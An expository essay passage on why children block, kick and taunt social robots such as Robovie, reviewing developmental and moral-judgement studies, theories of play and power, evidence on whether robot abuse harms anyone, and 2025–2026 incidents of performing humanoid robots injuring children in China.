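Robovie objected that this wasn't fair, since it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter answered that it was just a robot and wouldn't care. Robovie replied that it did care and that the remark had hurt its feelings. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, it said it was scared of being alone in the dark. A hidden operator controlled the robot, but 81% of the children later rejected the suggestion that somebody at a computer was controlling it.

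An interviewer then questioned each child for 50 minutes.

| What the child said | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Putting it in the closet was wrong | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| Stopping its turn was wrong | 70% | 93% | 57% | 73% |
| It was right to call this unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It should get paid for its work | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |
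| It should have a vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| A person can't own it | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person can't sell it | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |

For comparison, 98% of the children said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all of them thought it was fine to put a broom there.

A child can call something wrong without seeing it as a moral matter, so the researchers also asked whether it would be all right in a distant country where people put robots in closets all the time, and why. To pass the full test, a child had to say that it was wrong here and would be wrong there too, and give fairness to the robot or its well-being as the reason. For Robovie, 31% of children passed. Only 74% passed when the question was about a person, so the test is strict, and more than 31% probably had some moral objection to putting Robovie in the closet.

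Most of the children saw no problem with people owning or selling the robot. But in a story about aliens who find an Earth with robots and no humans, 63% said it would be wrong for the aliens to sell the robots. So many of the children may think that people in particular have rights over robots. A child with this view could agree that interrupting Robovie's game was unfair and still expect the robot to give way to people in a corridor.

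Few of the children spoke up for the robot at the time. During the closet scene, the coders noted a minimal reply from 1% of the children and a longer one, such as "Woah!", from 3%. The children may have disapproved but kept quiet because they had just met the adult responsible and were in that adult's laboratory.

These children had better reasons to take Robovie's side than children in the mall did. They had hugged it, and it had told them that it was scared and that the adult had treated it unfairly, whereas in the mall it only asked to get past. The children interviewed in the mall were also younger, from five to nine. Still, 27 of the 30 nine-year-olds who heard Robovie's complaint agreed with it, so children near the top of the mall group's age range can apply ideas of fairness to a robot when it gives them a reason.

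### One sticker for two

Younger children may distinguish less between a robot and a child. In *When it is ok to give the Robot Less*, Ayalon, Hok and colleagues (2023) told 139 children in the United States and 134 in Israel, all aged four to nine, a story about sharing. Two characters had helped tidy a house, but only one sticker was left as a prize. Rather than throw it away, the experimenter decided to give it to one character, who was always a child. The other character, who got nothing, was either another child or a robot.

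The character who missed out would have had no sticker in either case, so the story separates unequal treatment from ordinary loss. The children rated the decision from 1 (very unfair) to 4 (very fair). In the American experiment, their average rating was 2.05 when a robot missed out and 1.53 when a child did. The Israeli children, who had first seen a video of the robot moving jerkily, gave averages of 2.37 for the robot and 1.84 for the child. All four averages are on the unfair side of the scale, so many children thought that leaving out even a robot was somewhat unfair.

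In Israel the difference grew with age. Four- and five-year-olds rated the fairness of the decision nearly the same for the robot (2.17) and the child (1.98), but eight- and nine-year-olds rated it 2.78 for the robot and 1.49 for the child. The older group also expected the robot to be much less angry than the child. The American experiment found no clear increase with age in the difference between fairness ratings, although older children there also expected less anger from the robot.

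The children Nomura's team interviewed were in the same age range, so a five-year-old who kicks a robot may think it minds as much as a child would, while a nine-year-old may think it hardly minds at all. But age isn't the only influence. Nearly all of Kahn's nine-year-olds sided with Robovie, but they had met it and heard it complain, whereas the robot in the sticker story was a picture or a short video and never asked for anything.

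Children's concern about physical treatment doesn't always fade as they grow up. Ayalon and colleagues describe an experiment by Kristyn Sommer's team in which children aged four to ten watched somebody put a box over various things. Older children minded less than younger ones when the box covered an object or an animal-like robot, but just as much when it covered a humanoid robot.

### Friend or machine?

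In the mall, nobody introduced the robot to the children. If an introduction could make children treat a robot more considerately, a sign or an attendant might prevent some mistreatment.

Kory Westlund, Martinez and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Framing a Robot as a Social Agent* with 22 children aged three to seven and Tega, a small fluffy robot controlled by a hidden operator. An adult told some children that they would play with their "new friend" and others that they would play with "it". The robot and the child then looked at odd pictures together and sorted shapes. As in the closet study, an adult interrupted the robot during its last turn to put it away.

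The introduction didn't change whether the children said goodbye or whether they thought the robot should finish its turn. It seemed to affect where they looked, but inconsistently. Children who had heard about a machine looked at the robot more during the pictures (46% of the time against 34%), while those who had heard about a friend looked at it more during one of its turns in the sorting game. The researchers compared many behaviours, so one or two differences could have arisen by chance. With only about eleven children in each group, they could easily have missed a moderate effect on courtesy.

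Among the children who answered, 58% thought it was all right to stop the robot's turn, and 80% thought it was all right for a grown-up to do so. Some explained that grown-ups could stop turns because they were grown-ups. The researchers think these children were deferring to adults as they do to their parents. The children who objected said stopping the turn was unfair or made the robot sad.

Telling children that a robot moves by itself may matter more than calling it a friend. In 2016 Nadia Chernyak and Heather Gary described a robot dog to five- and seven-year-olds as either moving on its own or remote controlled. Those who thought it moved on its own attributed more feeling to it. According to Ayalon and colleagues, children who had a dog at home were more likely than other children to be kind to the self-moving robot. Children may therefore bring habits of kindness from home, and a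 few words about the robot can prompt them, although families with dogs may differ in other ways.

None of these robots was blocking a corridor or asking a child for anything inconvenient. A child gives up very little by sharing a game with a robot, so we can't assume that a child who is courteous during a game will also step aside for the robot.

### What kind of rule is "please let me through"?

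When a person asks to get past, others have a moral reason to move, because waiting delays that person. People in a corridor also make room for each other by convention. When a robot asks, the moral reason applies only if the robot minds waiting or somebody else needs it to arrive. A child who sees Robovie patrolling a mall has no sign that anyone is waiting for it.

The convention might apply to robots too, but someone has to establish that it does. Children learn which side of an escalator to stand on by watching adults or being told by them. Few of the children in the mall are likely to have seen adults make way for a robot, and often no adult was nearby to tell them whether they should. Some of the three- to seven-year-olds in the Tega study appealed to adults' authority when explaining what people could do to a robot, so young children may be unsure what is allowed when no adult is present.

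A child might also think that no rule applies. Turiel's followers recognise a third group of matters, which people consider their own business, such as choosing friends. A child could see where they stand in a public corridor as their own business until somebody complains.

An interviewer could use Turiel's method to find out which view a child holds, by asking whether blocking the robot would be all right if the mall manager allowed it. A child who says it would still be wrong has a moral rule in mind. Nomura's interviews covered motive, human-likeness and suffering, so we can't tell from them whether the children thought they were doing anything forbidden.

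A robot could also give a better reason than its own convenience. It could say, "A lost boy is waiting for me," which mentions someone the delay might hurt and uses simpler words than Robovie's scolding.

### The one who doesn't have to move

Children can know a rule without wanting to follow it, and some may have blocked the robot because doing so gave them an unusual amount of control. *Development During Middle Childhood* cites observations, published by Roger Barker and Herbert Wright in 1955, that children mostly appealed to adults or submitted to them, while adults mostly controlled children or looked after them.

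A child in a mall is usually the one being told to move. Robovie instead asks politely, can't make anyone obey, and gives way if the child stays put. That may be a welcome change for a child who has spent the afternoon hearing "hurry up" and "don't touch".

Some children in the Osaka mall answered the robot's request with a refusal such as "I won't", though they could have kept standing there without speaking. A child who refused aloud was treating the robot's words as a request she could turn down, which is some evidence that she was responding to it as a social partner at that moment. The refusal is weaker evidence that she enjoyed having power over the robot, because she could have been joking to amuse a friend or talking to it as she talks to her little brother.

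A child who says "I won't" may also just dislike being told what to do. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) discusses what psychologists call reactance, in which people who feel their freedom is being restricted may refuse, or become aggressive, to get it back. If so, the child wants to stand where she likes and needn't care what happens to the robot.

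Reactance alone doesn't explain why a child moves aside and then steps back into the robot's path, because she has already left the place she would be defending. It also predicts that children should lose interest once the robot drives off. Pleasure in controlling the robot explains the behavior better, and so does the simpler pleasure of getting a reaction, which babies show with a mobile. A child enjoys power in the fuller sense only if she sees the robot as wanting something and likes overruling it. A video of her stepping in front of the robot doesn't show which pleasure motivates her.

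Kahn and colleagues worry about a similar imbalance in the home. They ask whether a robot that fetches water and plays whatever game an eight-year-old chooses creates a relationship between master and servant. Children refuse each other's orders, and many psychologists think they learn about fairness partly through those quarrels. Kahn's team therefore suggest that a robot might sometimes need to push back. The Osaka robot objected to what children did and then gave way, which may have taught them that its objections didn't matter.

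### Cruelty to animals as "dirty play"

The best-developed argument that children mistreat things to feel powerful is about animals. The sociologist Arluke made it in a 2002 article, "Animal Abuse as Dirty Play", which he adapted for his book *Just a Dog*. He interviewed 25 students who had harmed animals when they were younger. They had shot birds, pulled the wings off flies and, in one case, lured a cow onto an electric fence. Only two reported doing such things alone.

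Another sociologist, Gary Alan Fine, used the term "dirty play" for the aggressive pranks, sexual talk and racist remarks of boys approaching adolescence. Fine thought the boys were claiming a right to things that adults denied them. Arluke applied this idea to animal cruelty, which he thought let the students try out adult powers such as keeping secrets, hunting, and deciding who counts as "one of us". One woman remembered making a neighbour's poodle misbehave and then spanking it, much as a parent might punish a child.

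An older theory held that children whom adults order around all day take out their resentment on the dog. Arluke objects that this treats cruelty only as a way to feel better. He thinks the child is also practising being in charge.

Some of what the students described resembles what happened in the mall. They usually acted in groups, and friends egged them on. Many enjoyed how living targets reacted, in ways that tin cans and road signs couldn't. Some spared pets but not strays, or their own cats but not other people's. A child who thinks this way might spare a robot at home but kick one in a mall because it belongs to nobody the child knows.

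But secrecy was a large part of the thrill for the students. Many tried hard to hide what they were doing from adults, and several said the risk of getting caught made it exciting. Children can't mistreat a robot in secret in a busy mall, though they may still enjoy the chance that a parent will appear. Another difference is that the animals could feel pain, while about half of the children in the mall didn't think the robot noticed what they did.

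The students rarely said they had wanted power. They spoke of boredom, fun, friends and curiosity, and the link with adulthood is largely Arluke's interpretation. One student, who had also provoked his cousins, said he tested animals "to see where they would break". He may have wanted to dominate them, or he may have been curious. The students were recalling events from years earlier, and Arluke chose them because they had harmed animals, so their accounts can't show that children who want power are more likely to be cruel.

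### The walking bucket

Children also push and insult each other in play, without wanting to hurt anyone. Corsaro (2012), in *Interpretive Reproduction in Children's Play*, calls one such game approach-avoidance play. In his example from an American preschool, Steven, aged six, walked around the yard with a large trash can over his head. A girl named Beth shouted that she saw a "walking bucket", and she and two boys went up to it. The boys pushed the can until Steven threw it off and chased all three back to a rocking boat.

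Steven then put the can back on. The boys ran over and kicked at him, but one hit only the can and the other missed. Brian (one of the boys) and Beth called him a "poop butt", and the chase began again. Steven never climbed into the boat, which was a safe base.

Much of this resembles the escalation in the mall. In both, the children approach together, push, kick and shout insults, though here the first kicks come before the insults. Corsaro, who studied preschools in the United States and Italy, argues that the children who pretend to be frightened have a great deal of control, because they start each round and can always escape. In his account, such games let children handle real fears by creating a monster they can manage.

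A large machine with a face might suit the part of the monster, and an angry one might suit it even better, which could explain why one child in the anger experiment was most thrilled by the furious Robovie. But a robot can't agree to play, as Steven did when he waited for the other children to come back and then put the can back on. His agreement let everyone treat the kicks as part of the game. Corsaro's children also run away from the monster, whereas a child who blocks Robovie stands still and makes the robot leave.

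Corsaro also thinks children enjoy pretend roles largely because of the power the roles give them. In one session, a boy of about two and a half played the teacher. When Corsaro, playing a pupil, teased him about his writing, the boy sent him to sit in the corner. Corsaro says most role play between the ages of two and five expresses power, which young children seldom have in real life. He based this on closely observing what the children said and did, and didn't measure how powerful they felt.

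### A robot that people obeyed

Robovie failed in the mall, but visitors mostly obeyed a guard robot that couldn't enforce its requests either. Edirisinghe and colleagues tested the robot, which Kanda also helped design, for ten days at a children's event in Japan, where it wore a security guard's uniform and managed the queue for a train ride. It guided 2,421 of 2,486 visitors (97.4%) into the queue. When it told people off for standing in the wrong place or not moving up, they corrected themselves in 52 of 54 cases.

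The uniformed robot was polite too, so politeness alone can't explain why Robovie failed. The uniform may have helped, since people obey uniformed human guards more readily than ordinary strangers. A few visitors said they followed the robot because of its role or clothes. But the researchers didn't test the same robot without the uniform, and they acknowledge they can't tell whether it made the difference.

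The visitors probably obeyed the robot in large part because of the rule itself. People who want a train ride already know how to queue, and an orderly line helps them get one. Four of the six admonished visitors the researchers interviewed said they had realised their mistake. The visitors had nothing to gain by defying the robot, whereas a child who defies Robovie gets to see it turn round.

Visitors also knew that other people could see them. Of the 66 people who said they would obey if the robot told them off, six gave this as a reason, and most of those six wanted to set a good example for their children. Staff at the event also stepped in both times visitors kept ignoring the robot.

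The robot's authority over children was much weaker. They often did not follow its instructions until their parents explained the instructions and encouraged them to comply. In a couple of incidents, children touched the robot so roughly that staff came over. The researchers interviewed no children, so nobody knows whether these children misunderstood the robot or didn't want to obey it. Edirisinghe's team expect such a robot to be less effective where there are no adults. Most of its authority over children may therefore have come from their parents, who were absent when children were alone with Robovie.

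### Why hit something that seems human?

Most of the children Nomura's team interviewed had abused a robot they called human-like. This seems odd if people are gentler with things that resemble them. The word "human-like" may explain part of this, because a child can call a shop mannequin human-like without thinking it has feelings. But about half of the children also thought the robot could perceive what they did, so at least some of them probably meant more than its shape.

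The children may have been pretending. The psychologist Herbert Clark argues that people treat robots as they treat characters in a play, responding to a depiction of a person without believing it is real. The Canadian children who punched at a cartoon robot on a screen, and the boys who kicked at a walking bucket, were presumably pretending too. If so, a child could call Robovie human-like because that is the robot's part in the game.

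Kahn and colleagues think it unlikely that the children in their study were only pretending. The children kept to their views through a long interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them, and their behaviour matched what they said. They also cite Rachel Severson's research with seven- and ten-year-olds and a robot dinosaur. Severson asked children who said the robot had feelings whether they had to pretend it did. Their answers revealed pretence about a stuffed dog, but not about the robot. This is good evidence of what children believe when they sit and answer questions. It is weaker evidence about a boy in the middle of a noisy game, who may believe the robot has feelings and still pretend it is a monster.

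Children may also see the robot as something between a person and a thing, and not have settled which rules apply to it. When Kahn's team asked whether Robovie was alive, 14% of the children said yes and 48% said no. The other 38% wouldn't choose, and one of them called it "half living, half not". The children's moral judgements fit this too, since most thought it wrong to stop the robot's turn but fine to sell it. A child in the mall could think the robot is rather like a person without concluding that the rule against kicking people covers it.

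This explains why a child might not hold back, but not why the child would want to kick a robot. Children also still apply some rules to robots. Many of Kahn's children agreed that Robovie deserved its turn in a game they had just played with it, and they were more certain of this than of whether it was alive.

The remaining possibility is that children see the robot as a being with wishes of its own and enjoy overruling them. This would remove the contradiction, because a human-like robot would then be more satisfying to defy than a vending machine. The refusals are consistent with this explanation, as is a child stepping back into the robot's path after letting it go. Arluke's findings on students and Corsaro's on preschoolers also make it plausible that children look for power where they can find it. However, this support relies on observers' interpretations and on comparisons with how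 children treat animals and playmates. The most common reason children gave in Nomura's interviews was enjoyment, and reading this as enjoyment of power requires a further assumption.

The anger interviews also give only mixed support, since neither the child who pitied the robot nor the one who was indifferent to its trouble sounds especially pleased about having beaten it. If power were the main attraction, children who thought the robot objected should have blocked it more than those who thought it was just replaying a recording. Nomura's interviews had no comparison group, so they can't show whether this happened.

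Uncertainty about the rules and the fun of making the robot react seem enough to explain what most of the children did. A wish for power may well have added to the fun for some, particularly those who talked back to the robot, but nobody has measured it yet.

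## Does mistreating a robot harm anyone?

Adults may have good reasons to stop children from blocking or kicking Robovie, even if most of the children do it for fun. Nothing known about a machine like Robovie suggests that it has feelings, so if the behaviour does harm, it must harm people, whether the children themselves, those who watch, or those who own and run the robot.

### Could it make a child crueller?

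In 2008 the British philosopher Blay Whitby called for a debate on whether people may treat human-like machines in ways that would be wrong towards a person. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist at MIT, went further in a 2012 paper, republished as a book chapter in 2016, proposing that the law might protect social robots much as it protects animals. One of her examples is a parent who stops a toddler from kicking a robotic pet. The parent wants to save an expensive toy, but also doesn't want the child to learn to treat living things that way.

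Even if a robot feels nothing, mistreating it might lead children to treat animals and people worse later. This argument assumes that children respond to a lifelike robot somewhat as they would to an animal or a person, and that their behaviour towards it carries over. They might get used to ignoring signs of distress, or kicking might become a habit. Immanuel Kant argued similarly about animals. He thought people had no direct duties to them, but that someone who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards people too.

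The argument that mistreating a robot is practice in cruelty applies mainly to children who think the robot minds being mistreated, probably no more than half of those Nomura's team interviewed. A child who sees Robovie as just a machine is hardly practicing cruelty by kicking it.

Darling drew on research linking cruelty to animals with violence towards people, but that link is disputed. In 1999 Arluke and his colleagues compared the criminal records of 153 people prosecuted for animal cruelty in Massachusetts with those of 153 of their neighbours. The animal abusers were about five times as likely to have a record of violence. They were also much more likely to have committed property crimes, and the cruelty came after the other offences about as often as before them. In a 2013 meta-analysis, Glenn Walters found that animal cruelty was as closely associated with non-violent crime as with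 violent crime.

If cruelty to animals trained people to be violent, it would usually come before the violence and be linked to violence in particular. The findings fit better with a common cause, such as a harsh home or poor self-control, that leads some people to break many kinds of rules. Cruelty to an animal could still be a warning sign. Kicking a robot is probably too common to be one, at least in the Osaka mall, where most of the children who did it presumably did not grow up to be violent.

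Violent video games may be a closer comparison, because their victims aren't real either. In 2018 Anna Prescott and her colleagues combined 24 studies that had followed more than 17,000 young people over time, and found that those who played violent games became slightly more aggressive. Two years later Aaron Drummond's team analysed 28 such studies and found a correlation of about 0.06 between violent gaming and aggression, which they considered too small to matter. At that size, gaming accounts for less than half a percent of the differences in aggression between young people. Kicking a physical robot with a face may affect children more than pressing a button does, but most children who kick robots do it far less often than others play games.

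Experiments with adults don't support the opposing argument that a robot gives children a harmless way to release anger. In 2002 Brad Bushman found that angry students who hit a punching bag while thinking about the person who had annoyed them ended up angrier than students who sat quietly. But most of the children in the mall weren't angry to begin with, so we can't learn much about them from either the theory or Bushman's result.

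No published study appears to have followed children who mistreated a robot to see how they later treated people or animals, and no experiment seems to have tested this either. The worry that such mistreatment carries over is reasonable but lacks direct evidence.

In 2021 Alexis Hiniker's team in Seattle tested whether children would speak to people the way they had learned to speak to a machine. The team taught 22 children aged five to ten to say "bungo" to make a slow-talking animated character speed up. When a parent then spoke slowly, most of the children tried the word on the parent, often as a joke, but few used it with a researcher. So children can transfer a habit from a machine to a person, but they seem to choose whom they try it on. The finding may not extend to kicking, because the word was harmless and new, whereas children already know that they mustn't kick people.

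Bartneck and Keijsers note that ethics boards may be reluctant to approve experiments in which participants have to abuse a robot. Researchers could instead randomly choose some nursery schools to teach children to be gentle with a classroom robot, then count how often children hit each other in all the schools. If children hit each other less in the schools that taught gentleness, that would be good evidence that how children treat a robot affects how they treat people.

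Tatsuya Nomura, who led the interviews in the mall, discusses in *Robot Abuse and Robot Addiction* (2023) how mistreating robots could harm children. He also discusses the opposite problem, children who can't stop talking to robots, and asks adults and society as a whole to protect children from both.

### What parents object to

Parents can dislike seeing a child mistreat a robot without proof that it leads to cruelty later. For *Parental Responses to Aggressive Child Behavior towards Robots, Smart Speakers, and Tablets* (2022), Naggita, Athiley and colleagues asked 332 American parents of children aged 3 to 12 to watch a short video and imagine that the person in it was their child. The video showed a 20-year-old actress playing an animal guessing game with a NAO robot, an Amazon smart speaker or a tablet. She got four answers wrong. In the aggressive versions, she then swore at the device,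 shook or slammed it, or did both before storming out. In the neutral versions, she gave up, sounding disappointed.

Each parent saw one of 18 versions, which combined three devices, two moods and three ways of expressing the mood (vocally, physically or both).

| Parents' response | Aggressive video | Neutral video |
|---|---|---|
| Would be concerned (1 to 5) | 4.15 | 3.02 |
| Would take the device away (1 to 5) | 3.42 | 1.98 |
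| Would reprimand the child (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 2.18 |
| Felt sympathy for the device (1 to 7) | 4.30 | 2.93 |
| Said the device was mistreated | 72% | 12% |

Aggression had a large effect on parents' concern, but the type of device had little. Average concern was 3.69 for the robot, 3.73 for the speaker and 3.37 for the tablet, and none of the pairwise differences was statistically significant. Naggita's team had expected parents to worry most about the robot because it looks most like a person. However, the parents rated the speaker at least as human-like as the robot, so the study can't show whether they would worry more about a device they saw as more human.

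Concerned parents mostly wrote about the child. About 29% mentioned a lack of patience or perseverance, 24% poor control of emotions, 24% aggressive or rude behaviour, and 14% bad language. Darling's parent has a similar concern, although these parents worried more about a temper the child already had than one the child might learn from the robot.

The parents saw something very different from what happens in the mall. The actress was frustrated and called the device a "stupid piece of shit", which would alarm many parents whatever she was shouting at. A seven-year-old who giggles while stepping in front of Robovie isn't losing her temper or swearing, and her parents might see nothing wrong or even laugh. Parents watching their own child in a crowd would also have to deal with embarrassment, which an online survey doesn't reproduce.

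### Anger on a robot's behalf

Bartneck and Keijsers compared how adults judge the abuse of a robot and of a person, using a spoof video in which people kick, taunt and eventually shoot a robot. The film-makers had recorded an actor taking the abuse and then replaced him with a computer-generated robot, so the researchers had both versions of the same acts. One group rated the clips with the man and another rated the clips with the robot, on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" (1) to "required" (7).

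The average rating was 2.40 for the man and 2.53 for the robot, both between "unacceptable" and "frowned upon". A difference this small could easily be due to chance, and with 127 people in the analysis, the true difference is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 points.

The researchers left out 39 people, most of them because they found the clips unrealistic. These people were less inclined to see human qualities in animals and natural things, so they may also have cared less about a robot. With everyone included, the gap grew to 0.20 points, which was still not quite significant. Each viewer also saw only one kind of victim. Someone who rated the man and the robot side by side might well have decided that shooting the man was worse.

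People might condemn the abuse because the robot seems human to them or because they think badly of anyone who behaves like that. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that cruelty to a robot can be wrong because of what it expresses about the person who does it, even if nobody suffers. Bartneck and Keijsers found that viewers judged the robot more harshly than the man for fighting back. They think viewers saw the robot as human-like, because disapproval of violence in general would not explain this difference. But viewers may also have judged the robot more harshly because they found a violent robot frightening, so the difference is weak evidence about why they disapproved of hurting it.

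The October 2025 experiment in *Beyond the Uncanny Valley* measured what 201 adults felt when they each watched about 35 seconds of robot abuse. Some saw a person break the legs of a spider-like robot one by one, others saw people kick and push over a two-legged robot, and the rest saw people hit, shove and taunt a robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. Average anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the Unitree robot. Viewers also felt more guilt over the two-legged robot than over the spider. Software that analyzed their faces through a webcam detected the most anger in those who watched the two-legged robot.

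The researchers concluded that people are more protective of human-like robots. However, breaking off a robot's legs isn't the same as shoving it, so the type of abuse may explain part of the difference. The researchers also describe the Unitree robot as fully humanoid in some passages and four-legged in others, which makes it hard to say how human-like it was.

Several viewers made the carry-over argument. One called robot abuse "a slippery slope", and another wrote that it could teach people to depersonalise living beings. These comments show that the argument appeals to people who have never read Whitby or Darling, but they aren't evidence that it is true. Other viewers thought property law already gave robots enough protection, or asked whether a toaster should have rights too.

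Being upset for half a minute is a small but real harm. The viewers in these experiments were also adults watching other adults, and a shopper who sees a five-year-old slap a robot may be more amused than angry.

### What it costs the people who run the robot

Operators can lose both the robot's working time and the robot itself. Nobody seems to have published figures for these losses, but the Osaka recordings allow a rough estimate of the lost time. About nine children an hour used force on the robot. If each delayed it for two minutes, one after another, it would lose about 18 minutes of every hour, not counting delays from children who only blocked it. At the German daycare centre, the staff's NAO permanently lost some of its usefulness when it had to sit down to avoid damage.

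Better-known cases of serious damage don't involve children. Bartneck and Keijsers mention hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that somebody destroyed in Philadelphia, and a security robot that a drunk man attacked in a Californian car park.

A robot's price gives some idea of what its operator could lose. One leading Chinese manufacturer was selling a humanoid for 99,000 yuan (about $14,000) in 2025, and some newer models cost less than 10,000 yuan, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), a report on robot shows in the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊. As robots get cheaper, the damage children do to them should matter less to operators, but it also becomes easier for people without experience to put a robot in front of a crowd of children. An operator at an amusement park told the magazine that anybody who could afford a robot could start such a business.

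Injuring a child can cost more than losing the robot. In November 2025, a humanoid robot kicked a five-year-old girl during a show at a science museum in Xiangyang, central China. Her family asked for 150,000 yuan. The company that ran the show offered 20,000 yuan on top of her medical bills, according to the Chinese news outlet 紫牛新闻 in *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026). The company later confirmed a settlement but wouldn't disclose the terms, according to the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網 in *5歲女童遭機器人「爆頭迴旋踢」！噴血慘斷4顆牙 官方證實：宇樹機器人* (2026).

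### When the robot kicks

The girl in Xiangyang lost four baby teeth and needed three stitches. Her kindergarten class was standing around the robot when it stepped forward and spun with its leg raised. Her mother, who watched the museum's recordings, says the girl was standing still. A museum manager said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and that the robot was still in a training phase.

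On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, in north-western China, kicked a boy in the abdomen. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1536* identifies the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes that the park had no clear barriers. Lim (2026), citing the South Korean news agency Yonhap, reports in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* that the boy had leaned in close. His mother said he was not seriously hurt. The accident became widely known only in August 2026, after news of a similar one had already spread around the world.

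The robot kicked the boy by accident during a performance. No account suggests that he had hit or teased it, and nobody has established exactly why the kick reached him. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video in which some people laugh and no adult appears to check on him straight away. The robot steps back and stands still, which could look like remorse, but its handlers may have been steering it.

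Three months earlier, a humanoid robot dancing in a shopping mall in Shaanxi, another Chinese province, had hit a child in the face with its arm. It failed to detect the child and kept dancing, according to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026).

These cases show that standing near a fast-moving humanoid can be dangerous, and a child who blocks, slaps or shoves one has to get at least as close as these children were. They don't show that mistreating a robot is itself dangerous, because none of the children is known to have mistreated one.

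Blocking Robovie is fairly safe because it is slow, stops for people and can stand still on its wheels. A humanoid running a dance or kung fu routine may keep moving even if somebody is in the way. It is also harder to stop safely because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. If someone cuts the power or shoves it, it may fall on whoever is next to it. Futurism describes another G1 that lost its balance in front of a crowd earlier in 2026, thrashed its limbs on the ground and hit a man in the nose.

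The G1 weighs about 70 pounds (32 kg), less than Robovie, but its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, as Prada (2026) notes in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*. The speed of the part that hits the child matters more than the robot's total weight. A 40 kg robot rolling at half a metre a second has 5 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 40 × 0.5²). If a humanoid's foot and lower leg weigh 3 kg and swing at 5 metres a second, they have 37.5 joules, more than seven times as much, and hit a much smaller area. Lim puts the force of the G1's kick at about 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest. The actual force depends on the foot's speed and how quickly the child's body stops it, so it could be several times higher.

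A child who learned from Robovie that robots stop when someone blocks their way could get hurt by stepping in front of a performing humanoid. Slow robots aren't completely safe either. The AI Incident Database lists a security robot that rolled over a child in a mall in 2016.

The official response to the Xinjiang accident seems to have been limited. The park paused the show, according to Chinese state media, and the boy's parents went to the police. TVB News, in *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026), reports that Hong Kong's legislature discussed robot safety two days after the accident, partly because a robot in Macao had startled an elderly woman, who ended up in hospital. One lawmaker asked whether the government would make developers keep records of their robots' decisions. The technology minister answered that the government would monitor the technology closely and act if necessary.

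In mainland China, the amusement-park operator told 中国新闻周刊 that the industry had no common safety standard, so each business set its own precautions. His park bans large, fast movements while robots interact with children. Staff clear the crowd before any big move, and every show has a safety officer as well as an operator.
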